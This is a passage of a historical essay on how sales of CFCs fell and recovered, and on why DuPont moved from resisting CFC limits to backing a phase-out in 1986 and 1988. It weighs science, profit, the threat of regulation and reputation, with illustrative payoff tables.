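Falling sales probably also weakened the case for the proposed cap, because for a few years the problem seemed to be shrinking without one. Rand had expected American CFC production to grow by 7 percent a year through the 1980s, and the cap was meant to stop that growth. But world sales of CFC-12, the main refrigerant, fell from 357,000 metric tons in 1979 to 328,000 in 1982.

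Public interest is harder to measure. Rabin wrote that the aerosol ban had appeared to settle the public's safety concerns. People connected ozone with spray cans, which no longer contained CFCs. Someone who was still worried in 1981 had little left to boycott. Shops did not offer CFC-free refrigerators or car air conditioners, and few people would have given up refrigeration. The use of CFCs in foam and solvents was even less visible, since buyers of a sofa or a computer had no reason to know that the manufacturer had used them.

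Several of these explanations stem from the lack of easy substitutes, which made controls expensive, gave many companies a reason to oppose them, and left the public with no simple way to help. The lack of substitutes also fits what happened abroad better than an explanation based on American politics.

### What other countries did

Officials from 13 major CFC-producing and CFC-using countries met in Washington in April 1977 and agreed that ozone depletion was a serious issue. Few of their governments went as far as the United States. Sweden's ban on CFC sprays took effect in June 1979 and Canada's in May 1980. Norway and Belgium also banned the sprays, while the Netherlands required only a warning label.

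The nine-member European Economic Community (EEC) agreed to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level. It also agreed not to add production capacity and adopted codes of practice to reduce leaks and waste in other uses. A capacity limit does not require companies to cut output, and those with idle plants can increase it.

European sprays still used 111,712 metric tons of CFCs in 1982, according to the European Commission (1983). Total European output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 changed even less. It fell 8 percent, from about 326,000 metric tons in 1976 to 300,000 in 1981, according to the Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985), whose figures include imports.

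Outside Europe, Australia cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 66 percent, Japan made a smaller commitment to reduce them, and Brazil capped its production capacity. None of the countries in EPA's 1988 survey had banned CFCs in refrigerators or air conditioners.

Even after Americans had almost stopped using CFC sprays, they used more CFCs per person than Europeans because they used so much in other products. In the mid-1980s, Americans used about 0.91 kilograms of the two main compounds per person each year, compared with 0.81 in the EEC and 0.48 in Japan.

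### World output falls and recovers

Companies in the non-communist developed world made 812,500 metric tons of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, the highest total up to then. Aerosol sprays accounted for 59 percent of it. By the mid-1980s annual output was 703,100 metric tons, about 13 percent below the 1974 level, and rising.

Most of the decline came early. CFC-11 production fell from 815 million pounds in 1974 to 638 million in 1979 and then leveled off, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Subtracting CFC-11 from the 1974 total leaves about 443,000 metric tons of CFC-12. For later years, *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), a table from the UN's climate office (UNFCCC), shows how CFC-12 sales were divided among uses.

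| World CFC-12 sales, metric tons | 1976 | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprays | 237,000 | 116,000 | 117,000 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 128,000 | 156,000 | 198,000 |
| Foams | 15,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Other uses | 31,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 |
| Total | 411,000 | 328,000 | 398,000 |

Between 1976 and 1986, CFC use in sprays fell by about 120,000 metric tons, while use in cooling and foams rose by about 116,000. This growth offset almost the entire reduction in sprays, including the part due to the American ban. Total CFC sales in 1986 were still about 10 percent below 1974 production, but they had risen 21 percent in four years. In 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, they reached about 425,000 metric tons, more than in 1976.

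The recovery in the United States was weaker. EPA wrote in 1993 that by 1985 American CFC use had passed "pre-1974 levels", but its own earlier data make this doubtful for the years just before 1974. American companies produced 376,400 metric tons of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974 and about 217,000 in 1985. Adding CFC-113, which electronics makers increasingly used as a solvent, brings the 1985 figure to about 290,000. So the ban lowered American output at least until the treaty, and most of the rebound happened elsewhere.

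CFCs last so long in the air that their concentrations would keep rising unless emissions fell steeply. In the late 1980s, EPA estimated that the world would have to cut emissions by about 85 percent just to hold concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 steady. Sprays by then accounted for less than a third of CFC-12 sales, so a worldwide aerosol ban would have fallen far short.

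## What did DuPont say and do between 1974 and 1988?

Until September 1986, DuPont told governments to wait for better science before restricting CFCs further. That month it supported an international limit, and in March 1988 it backed a full phase-out. Its main replacement, HFC-134a, was not on sale at either time. DuPont had picked out the compound in 1976, but it nearly stopped working on substitutes around 1981 and started again only in 1986.

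### The pledge of 1975

DuPont was asking where its CFCs went before Molina and Rowland published their findings. In 1972 it invited other producers to a meeting on "The Ecology of Fluorocarbons". It wrote in the invitation that the world was venting nearly a billion pounds of these gases a year, and that it would be prudent to look for effects on plants and animals. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 companies then formed a research panel, which eventually paid for at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories. Maxwell and Briscoe give a figure of $3 million to $5 million, probably because they count only the first few years.

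After the *Nature* paper, this research became central to DuPont's case. The company asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years while scientists tested the theory. *DuPont's Duplicity* (Moore 1990), a hostile article by a former Senate lawyer, recounts that Raymond McCarthy of DuPont told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative" and had no concrete evidence behind it. This was too strong, since there was already laboratory evidence for the chemistry, but the supporting balloon measurements came only in 1975.

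On June 30, 1975, less than two weeks after Johnson Wax dropped CFCs, DuPont ran an advertisement in the *New York Times*. The company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. The wording comes from *Du Pont*, a case study by the environmental group Greenpeace. DuPont also bought full-page advertisements in other daily papers and made much the same promise to Congress.

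The pledge had no deadline, and DuPont did not define what evidence would count or who would judge it. Read strictly, it required proof both that CFCs were depleting ozone and that the loss endangered people. Since scientists could attribute a loss to human activity only once it was large, DuPont could keep its word while producing CFCs until much of the damage had happened.

Greenpeace also quotes DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, as calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense" in a July 1975 trade magazine. Shapiro was a lawyer who, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, preferred working with regulators to fighting them. The quotation needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with that description and comes second-hand from an opponent.

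DuPont's other argument was economic. A company spokesman counted 200,000 jobs in industries connected with CFCs and estimated that those industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy.

DuPont kept its position on the science after the aerosol ban. In 1979 it stated that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". This was true of the published record, but it did not answer the Academy, because the Academy's 16.5 percent figure was a forecast. As late as 1982 a DuPont scientist argued in print that CFCs were short-lived. Linden (1993) reports in the TIME article *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* that DuPont's own scientists later agreed that researchers had largely settled this question in the 1970s.

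### The search for a substitute

DuPont began looking for replacements for CFCs in the mid-1970s. It identified HFC-134a as one in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. The company published its findings the same year. It had found several compounds that met its environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, existing uses of CFCs.

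Before DuPont could sell a compound that worked in the laboratory, it had to find out whether years of exposure poisoned animals, design a factory, and persuade customers to change their equipment. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the replacements DuPont knew of by the late 1970s all proved too toxic or too costly. HFC-134a was costly, and in 1988 it still had to pass its main safety tests.

DuPont nearly stopped its work on CFC substitutes around 1981. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". An expert team assembled by EPA in 1987 estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, and the expected selling price was higher still. Refrigerator makers had no reason to pay that price while ordinary CFCs were legal and cheap. Linden links the timing to Reagan's election, after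 which DuPont no longer expected further regulation. Both explanations can be true, because only regulation could have made customers pay more.

Estimates of what DuPont had spent by then differ by a factor of almost five. Linden gives $15 million for the late 1970s, which is consistent with another estimate of $3 million to $4 million a year. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade, apparently based on trade magazines from 1988 and 1989. Inflation explains less than half of the gap. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1977 and 1988, which would turn $15 million into about $30 million.

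The lower figure is more believable. Spending $70 million over five years comes to $14 million a year, or about $28 million in 1988 prices. That is nearly what DuPont spent on substitutes in 1988, when it was racing competitors to build a factory. The company seems to have had little reason to spend as much on products its customers did not want. Perhaps the $70 million included other research on CFCs, such as atmospheric science. By either figure, DuPont spent well under the $120 million to $150 million it had told the Federal Task Force each major new product would cost.

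### The Alliance and the "mature" market

In 1980, when the EPA proposed to cap CFC production, DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Linden calls it an unusual trade group because it joined the producers of a chemical with the companies that bought it, and the two usually want different things from government. The producers were a handful of large firms, but their customers included small businesses in every congressional district, and members of Congress were more likely to listen to these businesses. Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island remembered "a parade of CFC users" who came to explain what controls would do to their refrigeration business.

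According to Linden, this lobbying was one reason new limits lost support in Congress. Maxwell and Briscoe think the Alliance was hardly necessary, since the public had lost interest once the sprays were gone. They are probably right about the first few years, when Reagan's EPA did not want to regulate CFCs anyway.

The Alliance and DuPont also claimed that the CFC market would not grow, which turned out to be wrong. The claim mattered because the Academy's 1983 update suggested that ozone loss might be less serious than expected if CFC production stayed flat. Robert Watson, then an atmospheric scientist at NASA, recalled DuPont's representatives arguing at one meeting after another that the market was "mature". When Cicerone told an audience at Columbia University in 1984 that it was growing, Donald Strobach, a DuPont manager who advised the Alliance on science, said his figures were badly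 wrong and called him irresponsible.

Cicerone was correct. According to Linden, CFC output grew roughly 7 percent a year. In March 1986 EPA officials called a meeting and confronted the industry with three independent studies that all forecast growth unless governments intervened.

DuPont's officials insist that they did not know until that year. One of them, F. Anthony Vogelsberg, told Linden that the market looked flat if you smoothed the figures for 1980 to 1983. That is fair for those years, which included a deep recession, but it is a poor excuse for 1984 and 1985. A trade paper had predicted growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as early as March 1983. Watson, who had believed the company, later accused it of lying.

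### The ozone hole and the change of 1986

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been dropping steeply every spring since at least 1981. Scientists at several stations there had recorded a fall of about 20 percent in 1981, but none of them published it or checked with the other stations. Japanese scientists published similar readings in 1984 without recognizing what they had found. Joseph Farman, who led the British work, told reporters that CFCs were to blame, although nobody had yet proved the cause.

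The models had predicted a slow thinning over many decades, so the "hole" surprised almost everyone who worked on ozone. Some researchers thought chlorine was responsible, while others suspected a natural process specific to the Antarctic.

DuPont did not change its position for more than a year after the discovery, while pressure on the company grew. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups called for a complete phase-out within ten years, and Greenpeace campaigned at a DuPont plant in Luxembourg. EPA officials were saying publicly that an immediate cut of 85 percent was needed.

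In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a systematic review of the evidence. Joe Steed was the Freon division's environmental manager, and Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist DuPont had hired a few years earlier. They used models and assumptions much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, and accounted for rising CFC production. Almost every scenario they tried led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not increase, and senior managers agreed.

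The main change in the review was the assumption about growth, over which Strobach had attacked Cicerone two years earlier. The review did not depend on any new discovery about chlorine or on an explanation of the Antarctic hole.

DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its support for limits. Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, then set out the company's position in a letter dated September 26, 1986. DuPont still saw no immediate danger from CFCs at current levels. But all the models now predicted significant depletion if emissions grew to three to five times those levels, and scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It added that CFCs also contributed to the greenhouse effect. Since it might take decades to settle these questions, DuPont concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions" and asked for an international agreement to do so.

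In the letter, Glas pointed to measurements showing no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years and did not mention the Antarctic hole. When the journal *Environmental Conservation* printed the statement, its editor added a footnote referring readers to a comment by Rowland and a report from an American expedition to Antarctica.

DuPont said it could introduce CFC substitutes in volume in roughly five years "if the necessary incentives were provided", and complained that neither the market nor regulators had provided them. It would need that time for toxicity tests, factories and changes to customers' equipment. So when DuPont first backed a limit, it had a list of promising compounds and an old product, HCFC-22, that might be used more widely if customers redesigned their equipment. It also restarted its research program that year.

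Linden writes that DuPont "suddenly broke ranks" with other manufacturers. This is true of the European manufacturers, who suspected that DuPont was hiding a technical breakthrough. American CFC users had changed their position at the same time as DuPont, through the Alliance.

DuPont had asked only for a limit, however. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". This was consistent with its letter, because DuPont wanted all countries to act together. EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont's officials preferred 20 to 30. The company supported the Montreal Protocol that September, including its 50 percent cut by the end of the century, but still said publicly that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction.

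For decades the industry had called HCFC-22 "CFC-22", and so had DuPont in its 1986 letter. According to Moore, the company dated the first public use of the name HCFC-22 to January 5, 1988. A DuPont spokeswoman confirmed that both names referred to the same chemical and said the change was meant to avoid confusion. The new name is chemically accurate, but it also let makers of foam food boxes announce that they had given up CFCs while using a compound that still destroyed some ozone.

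### March 1988

On February 22, 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenged DuPont to honor its pledge from the 1970s. Heckert, by then the chairman, repeated the pledge in his March 4 reply, but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that nobody had a measure of how much CFCs contributed to any observed change in ozone.

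This was a narrow claim. In the autumn of 1987, research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, over Antarctica. That was strong evidence that CFCs had helped cause the hole there. But almost nobody lives in Antarctica, and Heckert could still argue that no one had tied CFCs to ozone loss anywhere else.

The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, removed that argument on March 15 by examining measurements of ozone instead of forecasts. In the northern hemisphere, ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and by up to about 6 percent in winter. *Ozone Warning*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the loss above the United States at 2.3 percent over the year. The panel concluded that CFCs were probably responsible. The losses were mostly below the 5 to 10 percent that the Federal Task Force had once thought necessary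 for such a finding, but they were larger than the models had predicted that early.

McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so at least one DuPont scientist must have known something about its work when Heckert wrote to the senators. As soon as the results were public, McFarland and Steed told the head of the Freon division that the world would have to eliminate nearly all CFC production for the stratosphere to recover. Senior managers accepted this in less than a week.

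On March 24, twenty days after refusing, Heckert wrote to the senators again. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* quotes the letter. Heckert called the panel's report "important new information" and set the goal of "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. DuPont had calculated that under the Montreal agreement the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century, even if countries made the agreed cuts in five years instead of ten. Heckert asked other producers to join in.

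Heckert gave no date for the end of production. DuPont was then selling about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. If not, they warned, there might be "changes in everyday living", such as rebuilding airtight offices to let in a breeze. They also maintained that the senators' challenge had played no part in the decision. Company representatives called on several senators that day to explain the new policy, but not on Stafford, who had started the correspondence.

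By then, DuPont had some replacements on the market: blowing agents for foam food packaging, presumably including the renamed HCFC-22, and new solvents for cleaning electronics. For cooling, where CFCs were hardest to replace, it was relying on HFC-134a. Two days after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the compound still faced health and environmental tests, which the company expected to take at least five years. "There aren't any guarantees," Steed told the paper. During a recent two-year test of another promising solvent, DuPont's biologists had warned that it was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

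DuPont's customers were nervous. American factories put CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made in 1987, and the appliance makers were depending on DuPont for a substitute.

### When the substitutes arrived

Later in 1988, Glas supplied the missing date in the article *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, which committed the company to a total phase-out by the turn of the century.

The replacement came sooner than DuPont had led people to expect. In September 1988 the company announced that it would start commercial production of HFC-134a at Corpus Christi, Texas, in 1990, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported. Earlier that year the trade press had not expected commercial production by anyone before 1993. By 1989 DuPont was aiming for the end of 1990, several months ahead of the British company ICI. It spent over $30 million on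 alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest effort of any producer, according to Falkner. The CFC makers also shared toxicity testing through a joint program, so that each did not have to repeat the same long studies.

DuPont introduced its first refrigerants under the new Suva brand in 1991 and was making eight Suva blends by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. The September 1986 letter's estimate of "roughly five years" was therefore about right.

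Meanwhile DuPont kept making CFCs. Glas told reporters in 1988 that the United States alone had more than $135 billion in equipment that depended on them. Most of it could not run on a new refrigerant without changes, and its owners needed CFCs to refill it. That August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* described users who feared that an early end to production would leave products already in service "high and dry".

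By 1991 DuPont's executives were encouraging EPA to move faster. In February 1992 the United States moved its deadline for ending CFC production up to December 31, 1995, according to the Clinton White House. Two months later DuPont ran another full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, promising to stop selling CFCs "as soon as possible" in the United States and other developed countries. It later reported that it had cut production for sale by 75 percent since 1986, but that it would keep selling CFCs in 1995, 20 years after its first advertisement, because the US government had asked it to.

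## Was DuPont moved by science, profit or the threat of regulation?

All three probably mattered, at different times. The growing threat of a strict American law best explains why DuPont supported an international limit in 1986, and the prospect of selling more expensive replacements made that limit easier to accept. New measurements of ozone explain why the company went further in March 1988. DuPont also wanted rules that would bind its European rivals. It cared about its reputation too, but that had never been enough to change its policy before.

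### The company's own account

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe quote Dwight Bedsole, who told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision nobody discussed its effect on "the financial end of the business". Heckert, the chairman, recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Glas, the head of the Freon division, seems to have been proud of the decision. His children told him it was fantastic, according to Abbotts's 1990 book review, *Making of the Ozone Hole*. He told the *New York Times* that doing something important "felt good".

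The dates support the view that science moved DuPont. Heckert refused the senators' request on March 4, 1988. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on March 15, and DuPont announced its new goal on March 24. Little else of importance seems to have changed in those 20 days. DuPont had no new refrigerant to sell, CFCs were as profitable as before, and governments had already signed the treaty. If the company had secretly wanted a phase-out for profit or publicity, the senators' letter was an ideal occasion to announce one. Instead, Heckert refused in writing, and his refusal soon looked foolish.

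DuPont responded to new findings again in October 1991, when UN agencies announced that ozone loss was happening faster than expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that the company brought forward its deadline for phasing out CFCs to 1996. But the head of the EPA was warning that the same findings might lead the government to set earlier deadlines, so DuPont may also have been anticipating regulation.

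Science alone doesn't explain DuPont's 1988 decision. Falkner points out that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not recommend any particular policy. DuPont could have argued that the treaty's 50 percent cut was a reasonable precaution, as most user industries still did. Hoechst, Germany's biggest CFC maker, had access to the same report but did not support a phase-out until December, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut.

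The company's account is even weaker for 1986. DuPont's scientists changed their advice that summer mainly because they assumed that CFC production would keep growing. DuPont, the world's largest seller of CFCs, should have been among the first to notice that growth, but its representatives had denied it for years.

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made its real choice in 1986. Its managers understood that a cap would eventually lead to a phase-out, because customers in growing markets would not stay with a product that might run short. A Harvard Business School case described March 1988 as a "very sharp" decision point, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it only accelerated a change already under way. Mike Harris of ICI, DuPont's British rival, took a similar view at the time. This would also explain Bedsole's testimony, since managers who had already worked out the finances had no need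 to discuss them that week.

They are probably right about the direction of DuPont's policy. But Heckert's refusal suggests that the company had not yet decided how far or how fast to go, and halving production by the end of the century is very different from ending it.

### A poor business

DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, which was only about 2 percent of the company's total sales, and made very little profit on them. After-tax operating income from CFCs was 1.6 percent of CFC sales between 1974 and 1979 and about 3 percent in the early 1980s, which on sales of $600 million would be $18 million a year. Profits may have been higher by 1988, after several years of growing demand, but DuPont wrote in its 1992 environmental report that stopping production would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results".

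CFCs had become a commodity that many companies could make and customers bought mainly on price. DuPont's advantage was its size. When American spray makers stopped using CFCs, DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, and the American industry had more factory capacity than it needed. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the excess kept prices flat after inflation for more than a decade. DuPont also had to give its largest customers substantial discounts. It tried to become the lowest-cost American producer, but the savings were not enough to make the business healthy again.

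A popular version of the profit explanation is that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents had run out. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, who said in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection and companies could now sell "new, more profitable compounds". DuPont's officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence. They must be right about the timing, because the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s. The lack of patents helps explain why CFCs earned so little, but not why DuPont changed its mind 40 years later.

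### More money from less product

The replacements looked more profitable than CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to sell less of them, but at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs and with few competitors. The large producers also planned to specialize in different compounds, which would limit competition further.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could be attractive. If a producer sells 100 units of an old chemical at a price of 1 and keeps 3 percent of its sales as profit, it earns 3. If it instead sells 40 units of a replacement at a price of 5 and keeps 15 percent, it earns 30 on sales of 200, ten times the original profit.

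But few customers will pay 5 for something that does the same job as a chemical they can buy for 1, so the producer earns the 30 only if the cheap product disappears from the market. If it closed only its own plants, its rivals would supply its customers, so it needs a rule that applies to every producer.

The producer also has to pay for the new factories out of the 30. If they cost 15 a year, it is left with 15, still five times its old profit. But if half of the expected customers find another way to do the job, it sells only 20 units, earns 15 and has nothing left after paying for the factories. So a company could reasonably hope to gain from a ban and still be nervous about it.

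DuPont's managers did talk about the business opportunity in replacing CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1988 the head of the Freon division said there was "a billion-pound market out there". Greenpeace quotes Glas saying that the world bought $3 billion of CFCs a year and that regulation was about to eliminate 70 percent of this, which created "tremendous market potential". The company told the Los Angeles Times that HFC-134a was meant for a market that took about 40 percent of the 330,000 tons of CFCs Americans used each year.

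These remarks show that DuPont saw a profit in the new rules, but not that it had wanted them for that reason in 1986. By 1988 the treaty existed, and any competent manager would have been looking for ways to make money under it.

DuPont's executives also realized that limiting the supply of CFCs would raise prices and profits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". But DuPont held its CFC prices steady after the treaty because it wanted to keep customers who would later buy its replacements. Congress then taxed CFCs in 1990 to capture some of the extra profit from scarcity.

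Profit doesn't explain the timing well. DuPont had known about HFC-134a since 1976, and its CFC business was already doing poorly by 1980. If the prospect of higher profits had been enough, it could have asked for a worldwide cap then. Instead it fought EPA's plan and almost stopped working on replacements. Admittedly, EPA's plan covered only the United States, and nobody yet knew whether HFC-134a was safe. But DuPont could have asked for an international rule and continued its research, and it did neither until 1986.

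Profit from CFC alternatives was still far from certain in 1988. The Los Angeles Times called the phase-out a "high-risk race against time", with strong competition from companies in Japan and elsewhere. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives, about 28 times the $18 million CFCs might have earned each year.

Some of the market also disappeared. DuPont had hoped to sell electronics makers a replacement for CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards. Many instead switched to water-based cleaning or began making boards that needed no cleaning. Maxwell and Briscoe say this hurt the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont had also planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress limited those too. These disappointments are weak evidence of what DuPont expected in 1986, but they show that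 its managers were taking a real risk.

### The threat of an American law

The threat of regulation fits the timing much better. DuPont nearly stopped its research on substitutes when Reagan's election removed the threat, and resumed it when the threat returned. By 1986 EPA had a deadline for proposing a decision, and its officials wanted deep cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Joe Steed, DuPont's environmental manager, and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first.

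DuPont's letter of September 1986 also shows this concern. Besides asking for a treaty, DuPont urged EPA to set up a committee of producers, users, environmental groups and government agencies. The committee's conclusions would guide American negotiators and become the basis for any further American rules "consistent with international agreements". DuPont was asking to help write the domestic rules and for those rules to follow the treaty.

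Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont preferred a treaty that negotiators had already weakened over an American law that would have ended CFCs sooner. Consistent with this, DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years rather than EPA's ten. A long transition would protect its CFC business and give it time to build new plants.

The threat of regulation does not fully explain DuPont's reversal in March 1988. The threat of an EPA cap on CFCs had not made the company cooperative in 1980. The Los Angeles Times reported that Congress was considering bills that went beyond the Montreal agreement, and DuPont's officials expected the panel's findings to bring earlier deadlines. But the company could have waited to see what Congress would pass and tried to weaken it.

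The science and the threat of regulation are also difficult to separate, because the panel's report both changed what DuPont's scientists recommended and made a stricter law more likely. Concern about either ozone or a stricter law could have been enough to lead a manager to the same decision that week.

### Rules for the Europeans too

Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American producers had already lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban. European companies such as ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had rejected a ban. Another law that applied only in the United States might have had the same effect on the American producers' sales of refrigerants and solvents.

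A company that cuts output alone may lose its customers for good. A rule that covers every producer costs each of them much less, because none can take the others' business. The company with the best research may even gain, because its rivals can no longer rely on the old product. DuPont was well placed to benefit, as the only large producer with a strong position in the United States, Europe and Japan.

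The 1986 letter cited "significant trade and economic equity questions" as one reason only international action would work. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont's support for the treaty depended on American officials ensuring that nothing in it favored European producers. At first the Europeans would accept only a limit that allowed some growth.

DuPont's main aim was more likely to avoid being restricted alone again than to hurt its European rivals. CFCs were expensive to ship compared with their price, so companies mostly made them near their customers. European producers therefore could not simply have flooded the American market after a domestic ban, although foreign factories could have sold Americans refrigerators and electronics made with CFCs. Equal percentage cuts were also a poor way to hurt European producers, because Europe could probably make them more easily. In the early 1980s sprays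 still used more than a third of European output, and the American ban had shown how cheaply companies could replace CFCs in sprays.

Maxwell and Briscoe also think that the large European producers had the same long-term interest in selling more expensive chemicals. The likely losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not make the new compounds.

### Reputation

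Maxwell and Briscoe report that Malloy, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, warned colleagues in March 1988 that other producers would publicly leave the CFC business if DuPont did not act. He wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit. The senators' letter had also embarrassed a company that, as the Los Angeles Times put it, "prides itself" on its environmental reputation. The phase-out soon became DuPont's main example of its new "corporate environmentalism", and in 1990 the EPA gave the company an award for protecting the ozone layer.

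Reputation is a good explanation for why DuPont wanted to be first and why it moved so quickly once the panel had reported. It was also cheap to protect, because CFCs were such a small part of the company. Hoechst was in a similar position. CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its revenue, and Falkner writes that its managers did not want any more bad publicity over them. (Environmentalists went on campaigning against Hoechst for years anyway.)

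But DuPont had made its pledge in 1975 and had since faced 13 years of criticism for not honoring it. There is little sign of a sudden public outcry in 1988 either. In an American poll that winter, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about it.

DuPont's record with other chemicals is a further reason for doubt. The company released PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, for six decades. Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits, and concluded that litigation, regulation and concern for reputation had all failed to deter it. But concern for reputation can restrain a company only if outsiders can find out what it is doing, and here the cases differ. CFCs had been a public controversy since 1974, while much of the evidence about PFOA was in DuPont's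 own files.

Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, finds that DuPont became much more sustainable after 1989, when its new chief executive, Edgar Woolard, made the environment a priority. The company saved billions of dollars by wasting less, but its record stayed poor in some areas, and its greener products did not grow enough to satisfy Wall Street. Woolard's campaign can't have caused the CFC decision, which came a year earlier. But Rome's findings suggest that DuPont's environmental commitments were more than publicity, and that they were limited when they weren't profitable.

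### How threat and profit work together

A company that would prefer no rules at all may still back a treaty because it expects something worse without one. Suppose a producer would earn 10 with no rule, 6 under a treaty and 2 under a harsh domestic law. Suppose also that the producer can't change the odds of the domestic law, and that a treaty would take the law's place.

If the chance of the law is *p*, the producer can expect to earn 10 − 8*p* without a treaty, which is less than the 6 it would earn with one whenever *p* is above one half. So once the producer thinks the law is more likely than not, it gains by supporting the treaty, even though the treaty costs it 4 compared with no rule. This is true even if its support makes a treaty only slightly more likely, as long as that support is free.

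Changing the profits shows what a replacement product or a foreign rival adds.

| Invented case | No rule | Treaty | Domestic law | Producer backs the treaty if the chance of the law is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| It can sell a fairly good replacement under the treaty | 10 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| It would lose less to foreign rivals under the domestic law | 10 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
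| The replacement is worth more than the old product | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0% (no threat needed) |

A fairly good replacement makes the company easier to persuade, but some threat of regulation is still necessary. The threat is unnecessary only in the last case, where the replacement earns more than the old product did. Foreign rivals matter because they increase the company's losses under a domestic law. The less the company would lose to them, the more likely a domestic law has to be before it backs a treaty.

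The example also helps explain why DuPont fought in 1980, when lobbying could still change the odds. If the law has a 60 percent chance, the producer can expect only 5.2 without a treaty, so it should back one. But if the producer can cut that chance to 20 percent by spending 1 on lobbying, it can expect 7.4 after paying for the lobbying, so it should fight. By 1986 even the Alliance's director expected a strict law, so lobbying was less likely to help.

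INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school teaching case, calls this kind of behavior "enlightened self-interest" and asks why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. One answer is that DuPont had little to gain then. It had no tested replacement, the CFC business was still growing, and before 1974 nobody was threatening to ban CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe believe the treaty could turn a marginal business into a lucrative one, which puts DuPont close to the last row of the table by 1986. DuPont's behavior from 1981 to 1985 fits the second row better, because the company had a promising replacement but did not ask for a rule while the threat of regulation was low. Its managers may have become more optimistic about the replacements later, especially once the treaty guaranteed customers for them.

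A treaty is also worth less to a producer if a domestic law could still follow. If the harsh law still has a one-in-four chance of passing after the treaty, the treaty is worth only 5. The producer should then hold out until it thinks the law has more than a 62.5 percent chance of passing without a treaty. DuPont had this problem after 1987, as Congress kept adding rules stricter than the treaty's.

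## Did substitutes make the treaty possible, or did the treaty create them?

Both are partly true. By 1987 there were cheap replacements for CFCs in sprays and ways to waste less in other uses, so a 50 percent cut looked affordable. But companies did most of the work on new refrigerants and solvents after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, and that work helped turn the cut into a full phase-out. Chemists already knew which compounds to try, but not yet whether the best ones were safe or how to make them cheaply in bulk.

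### What governments agreed

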